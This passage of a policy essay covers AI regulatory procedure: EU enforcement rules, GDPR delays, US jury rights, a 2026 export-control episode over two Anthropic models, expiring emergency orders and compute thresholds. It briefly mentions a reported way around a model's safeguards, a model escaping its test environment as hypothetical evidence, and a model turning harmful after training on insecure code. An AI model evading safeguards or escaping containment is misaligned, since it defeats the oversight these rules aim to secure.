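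The Future of Life Institute got less of what it asked for. Experts must now declare their interests, but they don't have to wait before taking a job with a developer whose model they have tested. The rules don't require the Commission to publish what an evaluation found. They also don't expressly protect the identity of a business that complains about its supplier, even though the supplier could retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access. Fewer businesses will complain if they fear this, so violations are less likely to be detected.

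The rules mention periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, but contain no procedure for imposing them on model providers. In July the Digital Omnibus gave the Commission power to impose them for AI systems (the products built on models) that are made by the same company as the underlying model or are part of very large online platforms. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) gives the daily rate as 5%. If this means 5% of average daily turnover, as it does under the EU's Digital Services Act, the developer in the example would pay about $9 million a day. It makes little sense for the Commission to have this power over a developer's chatbot but no clear way to use it over the model the chatbot runs on.

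A second set of procedural rules, for those AI systems, was still a draft in the autumn. The Commission took comments from 12 October to 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. The draft resembles the rules for models, with the same five-year and ten-year limits and access to the full file through outside advisers. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute broadly supports the draft but asks for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information.

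### What went wrong with the GDPR?

The EU has already tried to enforce an ambitious technology law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), against large foreign companies. The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The Commission reported in 2024 that national authorities had imposed about €4.2 billion in fines. On paper the GDPR easily passes the deterrence test, but its procedure made many of the most important cases very slow.

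When a company handles data across several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the case. Many American technology companies have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads most of the biggest cases. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the authorities in other affected countries can object. If they can't agree, a board of all the national authorities settles the dispute by vote.

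On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that Google, Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to consent to the use of their data. At the time, Google had no European office that made the relevant decisions, so the French authority could act alone. It fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months after the complaint.

The Facebook and Instagram complaints went to Ireland. In October 2021 the Irish authority accepted Facebook's main legal argument and proposed fining it between €28 million and €36 million. Other authorities objected, and the board overruled Ireland in December 2022. In January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints, Ireland announced fines of €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram.

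The French case was narrower, so the system can't explain the whole difference. But the pattern extended beyond these cases. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaigning group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major EU cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. In 2023 it found that the board had overruled three quarters of the Irish authority's decisions in EU cases.

The delays arose partly because other authorities often learned the details of a case only when the draft decision was finished, so a disagreement about the scope could undo years of work. Each country also had its own rules on which complaints to accept and when to hear the parties. A country that depends on technology companies for jobs and taxes may be less eager to pursue them, though this is hard to prove.

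In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on GDPR procedure, which applies from April 2027. It gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in the most complex cases, and sets a 12-month limit for a simpler procedure. The lead authority must send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so that they can object before it has done most of the work. The regulation also sets common rules on accepting complaints, hearing the parties and giving access to the file.

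These changes are sensible, but they come almost nine years after the GDPR took effect. They also leave the lead-authority system in place, and in a complex case the other authorities could still wait 27 months to see a draft decision. A frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time.

The AI Act avoids the worst of this problem for general-purpose models, because the Commission alone supervises them and a developer gains nothing by basing itself in Dublin rather than Paris. Central enforcement isn't necessarily fast, though. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against the platform X, in December 2023 and imposed a €120 million fine two years later.

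Central enforcement also removes a safeguard. Under the GDPR, other countries could overrule a reluctant lead authority, as they did with Ireland. If the Commission holds back because it fears American retaliation or wants to attract AI companies, no national authority can take over a case about a model. According to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk, worries about competitiveness had already slowed the Act's implementation. The EU could reduce this risk by giving the Commission deadlines like those introduced to repair GDPR enforcement, and by requiring it to explain publicly why it has closed a case or missed a deadline.

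### When must an American agency go to a jury?

American agencies face a different constraint because some defendants have a constitutional right to a jury trial. The SEC had imposed a $300,000 penalty for fraud on a hedge fund manager and an associated firm after one of the agency's own judges heard the case. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the defendants were entitled to a jury because the claim resembled an old common-law claim for fraud and the penalty was meant to punish.

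Agencies can still impose some penalties without a jury. In 1977 the Court allowed the federal workplace safety agency to impose fines itself for breaches of safety standards that had no common-law equivalent, and *Jarkesy* didn't overrule that decision. A fine for failing to run a required bioweapon test might not need a jury either, but a fine for lying to customers about the test results is more likely to need one because it looks much more like fraud. An order to stop selling a model isn't a monetary penalty, so *Jarkesy* doesn't directly affect it.

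The decision doesn't affect the state AI laws in the same way, because this part of the Constitution binds federal courts but not state courts. Illinois's attorney general would have to sue for penalties anyway. A federal AI law could avoid most of the uncertainty by having the regulator issue safety orders itself but sue in federal court for fines. Trials would make fines slower and perhaps less likely, so Congress would need to set a higher maximum fine to deter developers as much.

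## What procedure should government follow when it restricts an AI model?

A regulator with the power to take dangerous models off the market can also remove a harmless one by mistake. Officials might misread the bioweapon trial or believe a false report from a competitor, and millions of people would lose a useful product. Administrative law, the law on how government agencies make decisions, exists partly to make such mistakes rarer and easier to correct. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two of its most powerful models worldwide, which showed how much of that protection remains when government acts in a hurry.

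### What administrative law asks of a regulator

An agency first needs legal authority from the legislature. This requirement leaves the largest choices to elected politicians and lets companies know in advance what each official can do to them.

The government should also publish its criteria. If developers know that the limit in the bioweapon rule is 10% more completed steps, they can run the trial themselves and hold back a model that fails. Publishing the criteria also makes favouritism easier to spot, since competitors can see whether officials applied the same limit to everyone.

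American agencies normally take public comments on draft rules, which helps them catch mistakes. A virologist, for example, might point out that the stand-in procedure leaves out the hardest part of the real one. An order against a single company doesn't usually require public comments, but the company should normally see the evidence against it and have a chance to reply.

The agency then has to give reasons and support them with the record, meaning the evidence it had when it decided. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to uphold an agency's decision on grounds the agency hadn't relied on at the time, so an official who knows about the ruling has to find a good reason before acting.

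Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can review the agency's decision and set it aside if it is arbitrary or goes beyond the agency's powers. Judges check that the agency considered the evidence and explained its decision, but they don't repeat its scientific work.

In an emergency, an agency can act first and complete much of this procedure later. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy poultry it considered spoiled without a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards and argue that the food had been sound.

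### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early. Developers can choose these partners together with the government.

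The executive order had a sound legal basis, since a president can direct agencies and invite companies to cooperate. But its criteria are secret, so a developer can't tell whether its model is covered without asking. The White House took no public comments, and executive orders don't require them. No one can enforce the order in court, because its final section states that it creates no rights against the government.

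*What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick (2026), points out that the order contains no penalty for staying out of the scheme and no power to delay or block a release. It also reads the order as barring the government from making the scheme mandatory, but the text is narrower than that. Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement, but another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, one of which the Commerce Department soon used.

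### The export controls on Claude Fable

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

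As legal authority, Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a Commerce regulation covering products that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce has wide powers over exports, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020). But Mayer Brown considers it new to treat a model itself, rather than its weights or code, as controlled technology.

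Treating remote use of a model as an export was also new. Commerce had taken the opposite view of cloud software in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if Commerce already had it. So although the letter had a nominal legal basis, a court might well have rejected it.

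Nobody had published criteria that Fable had failed, and the reasons given for restricting it were thin. Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared use by foreign military intelligence, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg reported that the letter gave no basis for considering the restrictions necessary. Both reports can be right, because a letter can name a danger without giving evidence of it.

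Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that, by that evening, officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. The method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but without a public record, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic or the government was right.

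Other agencies didn't check the decision either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The second claim is debatable, because the part of the 2018 Act that Lutnick cited provides for an interagency process, including public comment, to identify emerging technologies. Kessler's claim is easier to defend under the military intelligence regulation, which lets Commerce notify a company directly.

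Members of Congress asked questions about the action in a letter of 18 June, which called it a significant new use of export powers that mattered to the whole American AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). But a letter from members of Congress can't suspend a department's decision.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable, sued the government and asked a judge for an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists the Administrative Procedure Act among the laws the company accused the government of exceeding. That claim would have been difficult because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from the Act, including its provisions on court review. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, a federal appeals court held in 2021 that it couldn't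 review rules on files for 3D-printed guns, partly for this reason. A company can still argue that an agency plainly exceeded its statute or breached the Constitution, but FedEx made similar arguments against other export rules and lost.

No court decided the question. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). DW cites a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

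In an earlier export case, the State Department stopped refusing a company's licence applications while the company's appeal was pending, so the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment. Courts sometimes still hear challenges to short-lived actions that are likely to recur, but someone has to keep the case going. Otherwise an agency can use a doubtful power for a few weeks, withdraw the order before a judge rules, and remain free to use the power again.

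### The testing framework, the accord and the deadlines

The government finished its voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't published it. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers, so a company that takes part may learn how its own model did. But unless they can see the framework, customers and competitors can't check whether the government treats similar models alike. The framework rests on the same authority as the June order and, like that order, doesn't provide for appeals.

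Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September, after meeting Trump. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, its four points focus on independent audits and internal controls. The companies could make these promises without a statute, and the public knows roughly what they promised. But outsiders had no formal chance to comment on the terms, and a moral commitment gives nobody a right to sue. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but only if the promise is specific enough to show that it was broken.

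The accord became more specific in December. The White House's AI task force had adopted its charter in October, as reported by Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December its leaders and the companies agreed on dates for the goals of what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls a "nonbinding accord". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

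- By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will try to have an independent committee of its board meet to check whether it is keeping to them.

The White House published these dates, so on 1 January anyone can ask whether a particular company has hired its auditor. That improves on the secret framework, but the pledges are still voluntary, and the dates don't include a deadline for auditors to finish any work. The government also hasn't adopted a procedure for taking a model off the market, the area where missing safeguards did the most damage in June.

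### Was this worse than a licensing system?

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an "FDA for AI" that would approve models before release, because he thinks it would invite political favouritism and capture by industry. But the real FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers defined by Congress. Even under a heavy-handed AI licensing law, the government would publish its reasons and companies could appeal. In June, Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately with the White House, under what Londoño calls "a licensing system in disguise", and the public learned about the alleged flaw from the press.

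Other developers' behaviour supports this. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were. Refusing would have looked risky two weeks after the Fable letter. A request is also harder to challenge than an order, because there is no decision for a judge to review.

Anthropic says it worked with the US government and others to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Londoño therefore goes too far in suggesting that the episode shows what happens to companies that refuse voluntary tests. The more worrying lesson is that cooperating did not protect the company.

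Whether the informal system is worse overall also depends on how often officials use it. A licensing law might delay every frontier model for 30 days, while the June controls restricted two models for 18 days, so the informal system could easily cause less delay in total. But a business can plan for a known 30-day wait, whereas Fable's customers lost the model on a Friday evening without warning.

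### The government's side

The government's strongest argument is that it needed to act quickly. The gun-file rules in the Washington case took 20 months from proposal to final version. If a model could give attackers working tools for attacking hospitals, nobody would want the Commerce Department to spend 20 months taking comments. That urgency is a good reason to skip advance notice and let the company reply afterwards, but it doesn't explain why officials couldn't put their evidence in writing during the following 18 days.

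The need for secrecy is a better excuse for withholding some information. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help criminals bypass them, and publishing a test would let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. But the government could publish the kinds of ability it tests for and keep the questions secret. It could also show the company its evidence without making it public.

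In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a US federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company ordered by the president, on national security grounds, to sell its wind farms near a naval site had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. An AI developer challenging an export restriction might have a weaker constitutional claim, because Ralls already owned the property it had to sell, and courts have long held that nobody has a guaranteed right to export. But Congress could give developers the same protection by statute.

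The government also wanted to avoid a licensing regime. An earlier draft of the June order would reportedly have asked for up to 90 days' access, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Trump postponed signing it in May because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, and that the administration dropped the idea of mandatory reviews. A voluntary system can still be useful, because officials who see a model a month early can start protecting government networks before attackers have anything comparable. But a letter that forbids access without a licence is a licensing requirement, even if it applies to one company, so the government ended up with licensing that lacked most of the usual safeguards.

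### Checking a secret test

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists accepts that the cyber test should stay classified but objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside experts are involved, so nobody is well placed to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared technical staff, and their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The government would still make the final decision.

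The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another part of the Commerce Department, to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The choice affects competition as well as security. A bank that gets a new model a month before its competitors has an advantage, and officials could use early access to reward friendly companies if the criteria aren't public.

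Both proposals are sensible and fairly cheap. The assessors would be more independent of developers than of the government, though, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors many of these centres. A developer that disagreed with the assessors would still have no appeal. The proposals also concern the voluntary scheme, so they wouldn't have affected the June letter, which Commerce sent under export law.

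### An emergency order that expires

A better procedure would let the government act on the first day and require it to justify itself soon afterwards. American law already works this way in other areas. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The Federal Aviation Administration can revoke an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The airline can then ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there was an emergency. The board does so within days, and it must decide the full appeal within 60 days.

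An expiring order for AI models might work like this:

1. On the first day, the commerce secretary signs a written finding that a model poses a serious and immediate danger. The company receives the evidence, with any classified part going to staff or lawyers who have security clearance.
2. Within three days, the company's engineers can meet the government's and reply. They might show that older models can do the same thing, or offer a repair.
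3. After 14 days, the order lapses unless a federal judge finds that the evidence justifies keeping it. The government also publishes a summary without the dangerous details.
4. After another 60 days, the order lapses unless the agency has made a full decision on a record, which the company can appeal.

The government could not renew an expired order on the same evidence. Otherwise it could keep a model off the market indefinitely with a series of short orders.

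If this procedure had applied in June, the first deadline would have fallen on 26 June, four days before Lutnick lifted the controls, so Fable's users would have gained little time. But Commerce would have had to write down its evidence at the start, and a judge might have decided whether remote access counts as an export.

A deadline could also lead to a dangerous model being released too early. A proper trial of whether a model helps novices make bioweapons may take months, so on day 14 the judge should require only that early results give a good reason to finish the trial, not proof of danger. The judge should also be able to extend the order if the developer delays the tests, since a company could otherwise win by stalling.

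### How the proposed emergency powers compare

The draft SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary halt AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs presents this as a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and promises due process. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would instead give the decision to a judge in Washington and set a much higher standard for halting a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

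| | Expiring order | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, then a judge | The commerce secretary | A judge |
| Required danger | Serious and immediate | "Serious and immediate" | An imminent threat of death or severe injury to over 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage |
| Time limit | 14 days, then 60 more | None in the sponsors' announcement | None in the press account |

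SAFE is closer to the expiring order and would be a large improvement on export letters, because Congress would have granted the power openly. But Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post by a company that writes about AI risk management, rightly points out that "serious and immediate danger" is a matter of judgment and that summaries of the bill don't specify what evidence would meet it. The post makes the same criticism of California's November proposal for an emergency shutdown power. Another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Homeland Security Department emergency powers and require developers to keep the ability to shut their models down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Someone needs to check that ability in advance, because a shutdown order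 is of little use if the company can't carry it out.

Anthropic's draft protects developers best, but Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The main problem is the word "imminent". Suppose a model fails the bioweapon trial badly, but nobody knows of any terrorist group planning to use it. A judge might accept that the danger is serious but say that no particular attack is imminent, and the government would then have to wait until it discovered a plot.

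SAFE's sponsors could avoid this by listing some kinds of evidence that are enough for a first order, such as a failed trial or a model's escape from its test environment. They should also add an expiry date. The emergency power should be the only way to take a model off the American market for safety reasons, though ordinary export controls should still apply to sales abroad. Otherwise, an official who disliked the 14-day deadline could avoid it by sending another export letter.

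## How can rules keep up with AI without becoming unpredictable?

Unlike an emergency order that lapses after two weeks, an ordinary rule lasts long enough to go out of date. Yet developers need to know what it will require when they plan a training run or a data centre. Adaptive regulation tries to keep rules current while still letting developers plan. The legislature decides at the start how officials will gather evidence about a rule and revise it, so companies can at least predict how the rule might change.

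### Five ways to revise a rule

Suppose a legislature adopts the bioweapon rule with its limit of 10% more completed steps, and expects the trial to look crude within a few years. A scheduled review would require officials to reconsider the rule by a set date. A sunset clause would make the rule expire on that date unless the legislature renewed it. A delegated power to amend would let an agency revise the 10% figure whenever the evidence justified a change.

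The other two tools start with companies. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from particular rules, and the regulator may learn that a rule needs changing. A regulator can also approve a company's planned changes to a product in advance, so that the company can make them without applying again.

These tools have different results when officials are too busy or too divided to act:

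| Tool | What triggers a change | What happens if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | A date | The old rule stays |
| Sunset clause | A date | The rule disappears |
| Delegated power to amend | An agency's decision | The old rule stays |
| Regulatory sandbox | A company's application, then a regulator's decision to use the results | The old rule stays |
| Advance approval of changes | An update that fits the approved plan | The update goes ahead |

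A sunset clause is risky for a safety rule. In July 2023 an American programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorists expired because the Senate didn't pass an extension. The Department of Homeland Security had to stop inspecting the plants and checking their staff against a terrorist watchlist, although the threat remained. A bioweapon rule could lapse in the same way.

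### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has the best-developed system for approving updates in advance. Under its older procedures, which suited devices that rarely changed, a maker of AI software might have needed a new review each time it retrained its model in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the agency to approve "predetermined change control plans", and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices two years later.

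Take software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its maker wants to retrain it every few months on new scans, and later to make it work with another brand of scanner. The maker's plan would have three parts:

1. A description of the changes, specific enough for the FDA to assess each one.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will receive and learn about the update.
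3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After that, the maker can release any update that follows the plan and passes the tests. If the retrained software misses more strokes than the protocol allows, the maker can't release it under the plan. If the maker wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to go back to the FDA, because the device would have a new purpose.

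The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. A change that the provider described at the first assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment.

A frontier developer could use such a plan for narrow changes, such as a new version of the filter that blocks questions about pathogens. It would rerun an agreed set of tests and release the filter if the results were no worse. Broad retraining is harder to approve in advance. The stroke software does one task, and the FDA knows what to measure. A general-purpose model can change in ways nobody planned. For example, when researchers trained a model on insecure code, it began giving harmful personal advice. A plan for frontier models should therefore expire when scores on general capability tests rise by more than a set amount, and the developer should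 then need a new review.

### How quickly does a threshold go out of date?

Suppose a model today needs 10^26 training operations before it can seriously help someone build a biological weapon, and the law covers every model trained with more than 10^25. The law covers such a model with a factor of ten to spare. But developers keep finding better algorithms and data, which reduce the computation needed for the same capability.

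If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will be 10^26/3^t after t years. It reaches 10^25 when 3^t = 10, which gives t = log 10/log 3, or about 2.1 years. A legislature that sets the threshold now and reviews it in four years would miss these models for the last 1.9 years.

Threefold a year is close to an older estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) quotes a 2024 study that found a rate of 2.83, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 range of roughly two to six. Newer estimates are often higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At Ho's best guess, the example threshold fails after exactly one year:

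| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until the model drops below the threshold | Time missed in a four-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 3.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 3× (the assumption above) | 2.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 1.0 year | 3.0 years |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 0.6 years | 3.4 years |

These rates are very uncertain. Ho says the guess could change from day to day, and the published estimates Ho collected have error bars that run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The rates also depend heavily on the method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its headline figure by giving some capability levels more weight than others, and the median of the same data is 16 times a year.

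Small developers may also benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more when a developer uses more computation. But Ho thinks better data may explain more of the gain, and a small developer can use some of that data without much computation. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation.

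The latest evidence suggests that older estimates of efficiency gains may be too low. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how badly OpenAI's models predict unseen text before their later training. This measure, called pretraining loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Loss also falls when a developer uses more computation, so the result doesn't measure efficiency alone. Still, a legislator who assumed in 2024 that efficiency would triple each year should probably revise that assumption.

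### Should the threshold go down or up?

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that compute thresholds must come down as efficiency improves. That is right for a rule about one dangerous capability, but a law meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to raise its threshold over time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continues, a threshold set at the size of today's largest training run will be only 4% of the largest run in two years' time.

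A fixed threshold can miss dangerous models while catching many that are far behind the frontier. An agency told only to "update the threshold" wouldn't know which problem to fix, so the statute should specify the purpose.

Lowering the threshold works only for a while. Five tenfold cuts would lower it from 10^25 to 10^20 operations, which one high-end AI chip can perform in about three days. *The Closing Window* warns that regulating by computation would probably stop working if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Before then, a falling threshold would cover thousands of harmless models, so the duties for models just above it should be light, perhaps a single screening test.

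A definition can also be written to update itself. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that legislators added this clause to keep the bill from going out of date, and later replaced it with the cost condition. The clause would have stayed current, but a developer would have had to predict its model's benchmark scores to know whether the law applied.

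The Institute for Law & AI also discusses an approach from American chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known chemicals, and a manufacturer needs to go through the agency before making anything that isn't on it. An AI regulator could likewise treat a model as "frontier" until officials understood its capabilities and risks, then move it to a list of familiar models. This would target the models that governments know least about, but the regulator would need a good test of when it knows enough about a model.

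Developers have recently proposed pretraining loss as another measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues for using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki suggested that companies commit not to go below a given loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss should stay useful longer than a limit on computation, because more efficient training can lower the loss without using more computation.

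Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while its loss stayed the same. OpenAI also measured loss on its own private code, so a regulator would need a shared set of secret texts to compare companies.

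### Who can change the AI laws?

The EU gives its executive more power to revise AI law than California or New York does:

| Law | What might change | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The compute threshold, and the benchmarks for the stricter class of models | The Commission, by delegated act |
| EU AI Act | High-risk uses within the eight areas already listed | The Commission, by delegated act |
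| EU AI Act | New high-risk areas and the list of banned practices | The European Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
| SB 53 | The compute threshold and the definitions of covered developers | The California legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| SB 53 | Which federal incident-reporting rules a developer may follow instead | The Office of Emergency Services, by regulation |
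| RAISE Act | Details of how the duties apply | The new office in the Department of Financial Services, by rule |
| RAISE Act | The definitions in the act itself | The New York legislature |

A delegated act is a measure by which the European Commission changes or supplements parts of an EU law. The Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the procedure. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. It then notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the measure within three months, and they can extend that period by another three. Either can also take away the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time. Otherwise the power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically.

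A new threshold can take effect within three to six months of the Commission adopting it, and elected politicians can still veto it. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend the threshold as technology develops, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original figure of 10^25. The article sets no deadline for deciding whether the figure is still right.

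California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. If legislators agree and the governor signs a bill that autumn, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By Ho's best guess, the computation needed for a given capability will have fallen tenfold between the recommendations and the new law.

New York's office can write rules. However, the Institute for Law & AI explains that an agency can generally clarify a statutory definition but not override it. The office could settle how developers should count computation, for example, but it probably couldn't change the threshold.

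### How long do agencies take?

In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 58 significant workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took more than seven years on average to develop and issue, with times ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Officials and outside experts blamed the growing number of procedural requirements, shifting priorities and the strict test that courts apply to these rules.

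Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about 2,000-fold in seven years. But workplace safety rules are unusually slow to make, and most of them affect thousands of employers, so an AI agency could probably write its rules faster.

Congress could shorten the rulemaking procedure. The White House reviews economically important rules before agencies issue them, which typically adds several months. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a statute can waive this review, shorten the period for public comment or set a deadline for the final rule. These shortcuts are easier to justify when an agency is only changing a number in an existing rule, because the public has already had a chance to comment on the rest.

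Agencies also rarely plan to revise their rules. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen found few American health, safety and environmental programmes that both produced new knowledge about a risk and changed the rules when that knowledge arrived.

The regulation of fine particles in the air is one of the better examples of scheduled reviews. The Environmental Protection Agency must review its air quality limits every five years. After it set its first limit on fine particles in 1997, Congress paid for a large research programme on how they harm people, which gave the next reviews more evidence to use. But the agency finished those reviews late, in 2006, 2012 and 2020. It finished the 2012 review after several states and health groups took it to court. A review date in an AI law is therefore more useful if someone outside the agency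 can sue when officials miss it.

### Where does the EU's evidence go?

According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must consider larger changes, such as new high-risk areas. It must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

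The first yearly review shows how little a review can achieve without evidence. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, most participating member states saw no need to change the lists, but they also said it was too early to tell and data was scarce. They were right, since no authority had yet enforced the bans and the high-risk duties hadn't started. One country suggested considering a ban on AI intended to create or spread malware. The Commission thought other EU laws covered the danger and marked it for monitoring.

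The Commission also consulted the public and searched databases of AI incidents. But it questioned the member states in May and June 2025, almost a year before it published the review. Because AI changes quickly, a yearly review that relies on answers that old is out of date when it is published.

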